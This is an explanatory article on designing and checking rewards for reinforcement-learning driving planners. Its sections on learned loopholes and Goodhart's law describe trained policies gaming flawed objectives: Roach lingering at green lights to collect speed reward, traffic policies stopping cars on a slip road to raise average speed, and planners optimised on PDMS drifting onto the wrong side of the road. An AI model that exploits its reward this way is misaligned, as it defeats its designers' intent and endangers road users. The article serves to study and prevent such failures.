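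ZTRS trained without the filter, which may explain part of its lead over GTRS-Dense in lane keeping. When Guo and colleagues briefly continued training GTRS-Dense with the original scores restored, lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points in affected test scenes, but successive plans became less consistent and the total score did not clearly change. But without the filter, ZTRS can lose points for crossing the centre line to get round the van even if the human driver did the same.

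## Finding flaws in an objective before training

Training is a slow way to discover that an objective is wrong. CaRL trained for a week, but anyone can calculate in a few minutes the reward that two hypothetical drives would receive under its objective. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) presents eight checks of this kind and applies them to published driving rewards.

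Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and examined 10 closely. Nine of the ten left out something the checks needed, such as the discount factor or the events that end an episode, so Knox and colleagues asked the researchers for the missing details. The findings below describe the rewards of that period.

| Check | Sign of a problem | What the survey found |
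|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 rewards |
| 2. Preference order | The worse of two drives scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained planner repeats bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One clear case, none catastrophic |
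| 5. Missing terms | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 rewards |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the planner drove well | 8 of 8 groups that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the training problem | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks is faulty, while failing any of the last three is a warning. The article's first version, from 2021, still treated missing terms as a warning. Designers can do every check before training except the fourth, which needs a trained planner.

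The first check is whether a reward measures outcomes rather than giving hints on how to achieve them. Of the 13 rewards that failed, one penalised every lane change and another penalised any steering away from straight ahead. The first would penalise a car for moving over to give an erratic driver more room. Potential-based shaping would have made such hints harmless, but none of the eight shaped rewards in the closely examined group came with that guarantee. These hints have remained common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among the usual reward terms in CARLA.

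### Crashing halfway or staying parked

People find it hard to give a drive a numerical score, but they can often say which of two drives is better. If nearly everyone prefers one drive and the reward function scores the other higher, the reward function is wrong. Knox and colleagues compared a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. The second is obviously better. They added up the rewards for each drive without discounting, and wherever a paper left details open, they made assumptions that favored the moving car.

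The calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table shows five of the nine, with a completed drive for comparison.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
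| CIRL, urban driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, urban driving, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele and colleagues, intersections, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

CARLA's original reward, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the simulator, gives one point for each metre travelled along the route. According to Knox and colleagues, damage is measured from 0 to 1 and weighted by 0.00002, so wrecking the car cancels only the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Their article prints −516 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but its formula gives the −2,342 shown here, which also fits the rest of the calculation.

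Jaeger and colleagues trace the dominant reward design in CARLA, including the rewards of Roach and Think2Drive, back to the reward by Toromanoff and colleagues. In Jaeger and colleagues' reconstruction of Think2Drive's reward, the car loses 11 points for a collision at 10 m/s and regains them by driving 11 metres.

### The indifference point

The last two rewards in the table pass this test, but their crash penalties may still be too small. A real planner crashes on only some drives and completes the rest, so it is more useful to calculate how often it can crash before staying parked scores higher.

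Let $p$ be the share of drives that the car completes, and suppose all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $G$ is the total reward for that kind of drive. Solving for $p$ gives the indifference point:

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

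At this point there are $p/(1-p)$ completed drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in the crash covers another half of the route. On a route of length $L$, the distance per crash is therefore

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

For the intersection reward, $p$ is $9.1/10.9 = 0.835$, or about five completed turns per crash. The turn is 20 metres long, so the distance per crash is 110 metres. LeTS-Drive's reward gives 1.02 kilometres per crash.

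Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American crash statistics. As a rough lower bound on the level of safety society tolerates, they took the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-old drivers and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being legally drunk. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, favours driving with a planner that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers, whose rate by that comparison is roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres.

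The comparison is a little unfair, because the statistics cover all roads and include only crashes the police recorded, whereas these rewards apply to a few difficult metres of driving. But one crash for every five turns would be unacceptable at any intersection.

The result also depends on how staying parked is scored. LeTS-Drive's reward has no positive terms, so even a perfect drive scores −31. Driving beats staying parked only because Knox and colleagues penalise the parked car for two minutes of lost time. If the parked car scored zero instead, the reward would favour never driving. Users of the test therefore need to decide first whether "parked" means waiting at the start with the clock running or not making the trip.

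### Choosing a penalty from an acceptable crash rate

Designers can run the calculation backwards to find the penalty they need. Suppose a 10-kilometre route pays 100 points, spread evenly over the distance, and a parked car gets 0. A crash costs a penalty $P$, so crashing halfway scores $50 - P$. With a penalty of 200, that is −150, and the indifference point satisfies

$$0 = 100p - 150(1-p), \qquad p = 0.6$$

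This means 1.5 completed drives for every crash. They cover 15 kilometres, and the drive that ends in the crash adds 5, so driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 20 kilometres. For any penalty above 50, the same steps give

$$D = \left(\frac{P - 50}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times 10 = \frac{P}{10}\ \text{kilometres}$$

Each kilometre earns 10 points, so a crash penalty of $P$ points cancels the reward for $P/10$ kilometres. If the designer wants at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be 5 million points.

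A crash penalty of 5 million points looks absurd next to a reward of 100 for a 10-kilometre ride, mostly because each point is worth so little. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every term in money, which would make the weights unnecessary. If the ride is worth $20, 5 million points are worth $1 million. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so $1 million for an average crash is high but not unreasonable.

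### The objection to large penalties

One objection to such a penalty is that the planner will learn not to move. An untrained planner that crashes every 100 metres would earn 10 points per kilometre and lose 50 million. Its best option is therefore to stay parked, which gives it no practice at driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for training depends on how well the planner drives at the time. In the example above, a planner that crashes every 5 kilometres gains from driving only if the penalty is below 50. Once it crashes only every 1,000 kilometres, it gains from driving at any penalty below 10,000. They therefore recommend setting the true objective at the start, including the correct crash penalty, and training with a smaller penalty that rises to the correct value as the planner improves. The smaller penalty is a temporary form of shaping. Starting from a planner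 that already drives reasonably well would also help.

This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues left the experiment to future work. The planner also has to experience crashes to learn from the penalty, which is difficult in practice because a good planner rarely crashes. At one crash per 500,000 kilometres, a batch of 1,000 ten-kilometre drives has only a 2% chance of including a crash. CaRL's 300 million training steps come to about 137,000 kilometres at its average test speed, so a planner that crashed this rarely would probably complete all of CaRL's training without a crash. At the same crash rate, GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion kilometres would include about 3,200 crashes.

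### Applying the test to CaRL

CaRL's reward fails the crash-or-idle test because a car that crashes halfway through a route scores higher than one that stays parked. A full route earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 1, so the car that crashes scores 49. The parked car scores 0 because standing still for more than 90 seconds ends the episode without a penalty, according to the appendix by Jaeger and colleagues.

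On a one-kilometre training route, the car earns enough reward in 10 metres to offset the penalty for a crash. Discounting, which the test leaves out, hardly changes this. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99 and its average test speed, a car that crashes after about two seconds of driving already scores higher than one that stays parked. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to make crashing halfway score lower than staying parked, and it would have to be 50 million for one crash to offset 500,000 kilometres of driving on such short routes.

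The penalty is small so that an untrained planner does not lose points for starting to drive, and Jaeger and colleagues have seen planners get stuck standing still. In one experiment they changed the reward to match nuPlan's score, with separate rewards for comfort, time-to-collision and keeping to the speed limit. A stationary car collects all three. The change worked in nuPlan, where each scene starts with the car moving at the human driver's speed, but it made results worse in CARLA.

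The failed test doesn't mean that CaRL learned to crash, because the test offers only two options. A real planner can also drive carefully, and a clean drive scores 100 against 49. In the CARLA test, CaRL's rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach and 0.43 for PlanT, the imitation planner.

What the test does reveal is how the reward treats risk when there is no safe way to make progress. Suppose the car is halfway along its route behind the parked van, and no gap in the oncoming traffic ever appears. If it keeps waiting, the episode ends and it gains nothing more. If it pulls out, it gains about 50 points if it gets through and loses 1 if it crashes. With a crash probability of $q$, pulling out scores higher when

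$$50(1-q) > q, \qquad q < \frac{50}{51} \approx 98\%$$

With a penalty of 5 million, the limit would be about 1 in 100,000. A planner rarely faces such a stark choice in simulation, so it may do well on the benchmark without learning anything about when to give up. On a real road, it could wait for help.

The nuPlan version of CaRL passes the test for a different reason. Its bonus for avoiding crashes adds up to 60 points over a full simulation, and Jaeger and colleagues scaled the ordinary reward down to 40% to make room for it. A parked car therefore scores 60, while a car that crashes halfway through both the route and the time scores $20 + 30 - 0.4 = 49.6$. But the indifference point is 0.21, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked even if up to 79% of drives end in a crash.

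The same test works for benchmark scores. CARLA's driving score fails it because, with a typical penalty factor of 0.65, crashing halfway through a route scores 32.5 and staying parked scores 0. PDMS passes because an at-fault crash with another road user scores 0 and standing still safely scores 0.583. However, a plan that would otherwise score 1 still has a higher expected PDMS than standing still if its chance of such a crash is below 41.7%.

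In the self-play reward that Distelzweig and colleagues used for a network with several driving styles, reaching the goal earns 1 point and a collision at speed $v$ subtracts $\alpha + 0.1v$, with $\alpha$ drawn between 0 and 3 for each car. A car that crashes halfway earns nothing for its progress, so crashing always scores below staying parked if the smaller terms are left out. Because the goal reward comes only on arrival, even a small penalty is enough to pass this crash-or-idle test. The indifference point is therefore worth calculating too. This is the number of completed drives per crash at which driving scores the same as staying parked, and for crashes at 10 m/s it ranges from one to four, depending on $\alpha$.

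### Missing terms, redundant terms and tuning

Two drives that differ only in something a reward doesn't measure receive the same reward. Knox and colleagues listed what a driving objective should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on people and things outside the car. All ten rewards lacked at least one of these, although Knox and colleagues call this judgement highly subjective. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress.

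Sometimes a reward lacks an essential term. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a reward by Lu and colleagues penalises collisions and leaving the road but does not reward progress, so a car that never moves gets the best possible score if other drivers react to it. The planner learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers, and because the other cars replayed recorded drives and would have hit it if it had stayed still.

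More often, the objective has a relevant term, but it misses part of what it should measure. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added risk terms to a driving reward, and the collision rate in dense traffic fell from about 62% to 38.8%, which is still high.

Measuring progress by distance has a subtler flaw. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the second. CaRL's reward also gives both taxis an average score of 50.

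Overlapping terms count an outcome twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both penalise damage to the car, so its total weight is higher than its weight in either term. Neither term can be deleted without loss, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. The solution is to split the terms so that each outcome appears only once.

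Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each group wrote a weighted sum, trained a planner, looked at how it drove, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until satisfied. The process removes obvious loopholes, which may be why the survey found no catastrophic ones. But it also fits the reward to one training algorithm and one length of training, and gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons. A reward can depend heavily on such training settings, as Roach's did when it worked with small mini-batches but failed with large ones.

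Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may tune shaping rewards kept separate from the true objective, and they may correct the objective when they realise from a planner's behaviour that they misunderstood what they wanted.

### Automating the checks

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. They object that the checks are manual and that nobody can work through every situation in which a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour. They call for automatic validation and suggest that programs that generate critical traffic scenes could be a first step.

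*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new scenes likely to expose errors in the current reward, so that the designer can correct them. In tests with a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than choosing scenes at random or choosing those that looked hardest. In one revealing scene, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, the flawed reward led the car to crash.

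Model checking is more thorough, but it needs a simplified model of the car and its surroundings. A program explores all the behaviour the model allows and looks for a case that breaks a stated rule. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies this to a reward that ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. One rule is that no other term may make up for a loss of safety reward. If the program finds such a case, the designers can repair the reward before training starts.

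*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison of preferences with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of drives agrees with a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The coefficient is only as reliable as the preferences that person gives. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses it to tune rewards by hand and to learn them.

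*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses people's preferences to set the weights in a reward function. The designer lists the outcomes that matter and removes redundant ones with a diagram of what causes what. A program then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes for a person to compare, choosing each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of terms in the reward function. The method assumes that a weighted sum can express what people want and that they answer consistently, which may be difficult when they have to weigh a few minutes' delay against a tiny risk of a crash.

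Trial and error has meanwhile become faster, because language models can now write a reward, read the training results and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots. One of them, CARD, uses the same logic as the second check. Before training on a new reward, it tests whether that reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures. This can catch a reward that wrongly scores behaviour the system has already seen, but not a loophole that no policy has yet found. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural.

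## Unintended driving behaviour that training produces

Some loopholes appear only in a trained planner. Jaeger and colleagues found a clear one when they trained planners in CARLA on Roach's reward.

### Waiting at green lights

Part of that reward depends on how close the car is to a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. After about 2 million training steps, one planner stayed stopped at a green light. It lost the speed reward for a short time, then received it again throughout the next red.

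A hypothetical example illustrates why waiting at a traffic light can score well early in training. Suppose the speed term gives up to 1 point per second, and a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 5. A car that never leaves the stop line earns full points on red and none on green, so it averages $40/45 = 0.89$ points per second, with no risk of driving into anything. A planner early in training that drives on might average only 0.7, because its speed is often wrong, and a crash would end its rewards. A skilled planner could average nearly 1 by driving, so waiting is only a local optimum, but a beginner has to score lower for a while to leave it.

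In many training runs the planner got past this stage but kept a trace of the behaviour. One fully trained planner approached a green light at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s near it, and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down improved its chance of catching the next red light. This guess fits the reward, which gives as much speed reward for a second at a red light as for a second of perfect driving. CaRL removes this incentive by giving reward only for progress along the route.

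### Keeping to the centre of a rally track

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in a realistic rally game, using camera images and the car's speed. A reward from earlier work paid $v\cos\alpha$, where $v$ is the speed and $\alpha$ the angle between the car's heading and the road. Guard rails run parallel to the road, so a car sliding along one still scored well. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance $d$ from the middle of the road:

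$$R = v\,(\cos\alpha - d)$$

On one track, this reduced collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre, and the average speed fell from 106 to 91 km/h.

The trained cars also failed to take the inside of bends the way a good racing driver does. Jaritz and colleagues attribute this to both the network's lack of anticipation and the car's tendency to stay in the centre. The second explanation is plausible given the reward formula. If $d$ is in metres, a car half a metre from the centre receives at most half the reward of one driving straight down the middle at the same speed, so it would have to go at least twice as fast to match it. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty can change which line scores highest.

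Another version of the reward penalised distance only beyond the edge of the road, which left the car free to choose its line within the road. This version led to more hits than the other two distance penalties but fewer than the reward with no distance term. The comparison covers hits and speed but not the line the car took through the bends, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from the limits of the network.

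None of these rewards directly penalised collisions. Collisions became less frequent during training because they slowed the car, but the final planner still hit something 5.4 times per kilometre across its three training tracks. This may be acceptable in a rally game, where even the best human players hit things, but it would be disastrous on a street.

### Stopping a car to speed up the traffic

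Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately produced such failures in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies of different sizes on each one, and evaluated the policies with the true reward.

In one traffic task, cars from a slip road merge onto a motorway. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest. For each car it controls, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward is higher for shorter average journey times and less acceleration. One proxy reward replaced journey time with average speed, a seemingly similar measure.

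Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the motorway traffic, but larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The motorway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven drive at 22 m/s. If it stops, the other ten drive at 25 m/s, and the average speed is higher, at 22.7 m/s, even counting the stopped car. But the average journey over one kilometre takes 45 seconds if the car merges and at least 91 seconds if it waits for ten minutes.

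The other traffic proxies had different flaws. Two gave too little weight to acceleration or to lane changes, and one measured speed only near the merge. The table shows all nine proxies, sorted by task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Policies did badly on the true reward | Sudden change as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Wrong weights | no | no |
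| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Wrong weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of journey time | Wrong concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | yes | yes |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | Wrong weights | no | no |
| COVID policy | No political cost | Wrong concept | yes | yes |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of total cost | Wrong concept | yes | no |
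| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weights | no | no |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | no | no |

Five of the nine proxies led to bad results, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Three of the four traffic proxies led to bad results, all with a sudden drop. Of the five proxies outside traffic, two led to bad results, one with a sudden drop. Proxies with wrong weights led to bad results least often, in one case out of four, compared with three out of four for proxies with wrong concepts. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish that as a rule.

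The count also depends on what Pan and colleagues varied. When they trained longer on the Atari proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, although the table lists no problem there. In traffic, giving the policy finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs per policy. It was positive, and often strong, for most of the proxies that went wrong. Only the proxy that replaced journey time with speed had a negative correlation, so checking the correlation would have caught the motorway failure but few of the others.

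They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. In one traffic task, the best of three detectors gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 89% of the time. For the proxy that used average speed, the three detectors did so only 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

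These policies control some of the cars on behalf of all the traffic, whereas a planner normally drives one car for its own passengers. A planner rewarded for its own progress would have no reason to stop on the slip road, so the experiment is better evidence about how a reasonable-sounding proxy fails than about how a single self-driving car would behave.

### Why more optimisation can make driving worse

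Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which the expected return increases fastest. The achievable frequencies form a shape with flat sides, like a polygon in many dimensions.

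A simplified example needs only two frequencies. Suppose the designers of a robotaxi want completed trips, but their proxy pays 1 point for each trip and 1 point for each stop at a red light. A trip takes two minutes and a stop takes one. In an hour with $x$ trips and $y$ stops, the limit is

$$2x + y \le 60$$

Training starts with an idle taxi and increases trips and stops equally, because each adds 1 point to the proxy. At 20 trips and 20 stops, the hour is full. Two stops take as long as one trip, so replacing trips with stops still raises the proxy, and training continues to do so until no trips are left.

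| Stage of training | Trips | Stops | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is full | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| End | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the number of trips rises and then falls to zero. A small change to the proxy can reverse the outcome. If the reward for a stop were slightly less than half a point, the last stage would move in the other direction and end with 30 trips, the best possible result.

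Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping training early enough avoids the drop. Their rule is to stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

where $\theta$ is the largest angle that the designers think possible between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, and $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction. In the taxi example, that length is $\sqrt{2}$ and the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance until the hour is full and 0.45 after that, so training stops at 20 trips. That is a third below the best possible result. If the designers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.25 and training would continue until the taxi made no trips.

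Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell after optimisation passed some point. Early stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of problem.

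The 19.3% is not an estimate for driving, because engineers do not write rewards by mixing in random numbers. The stopping rule would also be hard to use for a driving planner, because designers would have to estimate how often the car takes each action in each situation, which is resource-intensive and gives noisy results. They would also need to know roughly how wrong their objective is. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, where available.

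### Wrong objective, incomplete training or unfamiliar conditions

Bad driving can also come from a good objective. Training may have ended before the planner found the best behaviour, or the car may be in a situation that training never included. One way to find the cause is to use the training objective to score both what the car did and what the designers wanted. If the bad behaviour scores better, the objective is wrong. If it scores worse and training included similar situations, the optimisation is incomplete.

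Roach has had all three problems. Its objective is faulty because it rewards standing at red lights. When Jaeger and colleagues trained it with the larger mini-batch, the planner had started to learn to accelerate by the end of training but not yet to steer. This was an optimisation failure, because driving properly would have received a higher reward. Other researchers tested the published version on CARLA's staged hazards, and it scored badly because its training had never included them.

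The same behaviour can have different causes in different planners. Roach changes lanes at points fixed in advance by a route-finding algorithm, even if another vehicle is in the way. It does this because a training episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the lane the algorithm chose. An early version of CaRL did the same, although its reward left it free to choose a lane. Its input image showed the route as a line, and Jaeger and colleagues think the network learned to follow that line and ignore the lane markings.

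Changing the reward could not have fixed this, so they changed the planner's input, drawing the route only inside intersections and widening the planner's view of its surroundings. The rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the car sometimes took wrong turns, and the share of the route it completed fell from 94% to 63%. Training on far more data later raised that share to 82%, which suggests that much of the remaining problem was incomplete optimisation.

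### Useful behaviour that nobody scripted

Optimisation can also produce good driving that its designers did not think of. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car that, without being programmed to signal, backed up slightly at an intersection so that a human driver would go first.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a car whose reward was higher if a human driver crossed first. The car predicted how the driver would respond using a reward function learned from human driving. At each step it searched for the actions that would lead to the best result once the human had responded, carried out the first one, and planned again. The car backed up, which scored well because it made it safer for the human to go. It found this behaviour by planning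 during the drive, not by training a policy, but the same kind of objective could reward the behaviour in training.

Like a loophole, backing up was a surprising way to earn a high score, but it achieved what the designers had asked for. In a user study with a driving simulator, the car earned a significantly higher reward from people's responses when it planned this way than when it treated them as moving obstacles. This is evidence that the method influences people, but it does not show that the other drivers were better off, because the reward was the car's own.

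Planning around people's predicted reactions can be unpleasant for them. Sadigh and colleagues report that a car merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that the cost function matters more as planners get better at predicting people. A car with a selfish cost function still keeps out of people's way if it treats them as obstacles, but it has a reason to cut in if it can predict that they will brake.

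Their remedy is to add a cost for inconveniencing the human driver:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\big(0,\ C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{alt}}\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{human}}$ is the human's cost under the car's plan, $C_{\text{alt}}$ is the human's cost in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much courtesy matters. In simulation, raising $\lambda_c$ made the car leave a larger gap when merging. At a left turn, the selfish car went at once and forced an oncoming human to brake, while the courteous car waited.

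For Sun and colleagues, which decision counts as courteous can depend on the alternative that the designers choose. In one scene, a human wants to turn right onto a road where the car is approaching from the left. If the alternative is that the car isn't there, the courteous car slows down to let the human in. If the alternative is that the car keeps its speed, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car goes first.

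### Two cases on public roads

People, not training, set the trade-offs in two well-known cases that look like the result of a badly trained objective.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a built-in delay then held back braking for one second, in which a car at roughly 70 km/h travels about 19 metres. Uber's engineers had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's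 inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its Full Self-Driving test software could roll through all-way stops. The recall documents describe a deliberate feature that let the car pass the stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if the roads had low speed limits and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. American law requires a full stop at such signs, and Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

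## When a benchmark score becomes the training objective

PDMS began as a way to rank finished planners, and many research groups now also use it as a training reward. A high score is then weaker evidence of good driving, because training may have improved only what the score measures. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues examined the problem by comparing planners before and after optimising them for a driving score.

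The study used published planners and did no training. Most of these planners had first learned to imitate human drivers, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores. The study therefore tests the objective, not label-free training as a whole. A planner trained on the score from the start has not learned from human driving, so flaws in the score might affect it more.

The table compares five of the planners on the 12,146 scenes of Navtest. DiffusionDrive's second version added reinforcement learning to the first. Higher is better for every metric except heading jitter.

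| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
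| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Heading jitter measures how unevenly a plan turns. A four-second plan has eight segments of half a second each, with headings $\theta_1$ to $\theta_8$ in radians, and the jitter is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{7} \big|\theta_{i+1} - 2\theta_i + \theta_{i-1}\big|$$

A plan that curves steadily has a jitter of zero. A plan that heads 4 degrees left and 4 degrees right in alternate segments has a jitter of 1.68, about the average for ReCogDrive-2B after training. Jitter is misleadingly high for a car that hardly moves, because a shift of a few centimetres can then change the heading a lot.

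Four of the five planners scored higher but planned more jagged paths and kept to their lanes less well. NoRD improved on every measure in the table, but it started from a much weaker imitation-trained planner. Its progress term rose by 0.091, even though the car drove slightly slower, because more of its plans passed the gates (92.3%, up from 81.7%) and PDMS gives no progress credit to plans that fail one. Among the plans that passed, average progress stayed at about 0.85.

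### Driving on the wrong side of the road

PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. This lets a car pull out round a parked van, but it also lets a car use the wrong side of the road for no reason. To confirm this, Zhu and colleagues took plans that follow the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speeds. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted plans in which both passed the gates, scored the same on time-to-collision and comfort, and made almost the same progress. The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the lane direction, but the mean difference in PDMS was only 0.00002.

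Including driving direction in the score would have separated the plans. The wrong-way plans would have scored 0.278 lower on average if direction had a weight of 5, the same as progress, and 0.797 lower if it were a gate, as in EPDMS.

TOAD, a search method, shows how optimising a score can worsen something the score leaves out, in this case driving direction. It searches for a plan with a higher predicted score while the car drives, without changing the network's weights. On Navhard, one round of search raised the PDMS of the top-ranked candidate by 0.008 but lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD selects its plan by a rule that also penalises discomfort and distance from the original proposal, so it may not use the top-ranked candidate. Later in the search, this rule chose plans with better direction scores. When the search objective included direction, the direction score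 rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 in recorded scenes. The two versions also use different networks and weights, so the added term may not explain the whole difference.

### Comfort limits that almost every plan meets

Zhu and colleagues also found that plans failed the PDMS comfort check in only 410 of 291,504 cases (0.14%) across 24 planner configurations on Navtest. No plan can fail one of the check's six parts, the limit on sideways acceleration, because the simulator's vehicle model always gives a value of zero for it. On Navhard, human drivers and both versions of DiffusionDrive used only about a third of the allowed range on average, even for the quantity closest to its limit.

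As a result, many trajectories tie for the highest score. DiffusionDrive's second version has 800 candidate trajectories per scene. In 274 of 450 Navhard scenes, more than one of them had the highest PDMS, with about 147 tied on average. The heading jitter of tied trajectories ranged from 0.43 to 7.29, but a training method that compares plans by score would not favor the smoother ones.

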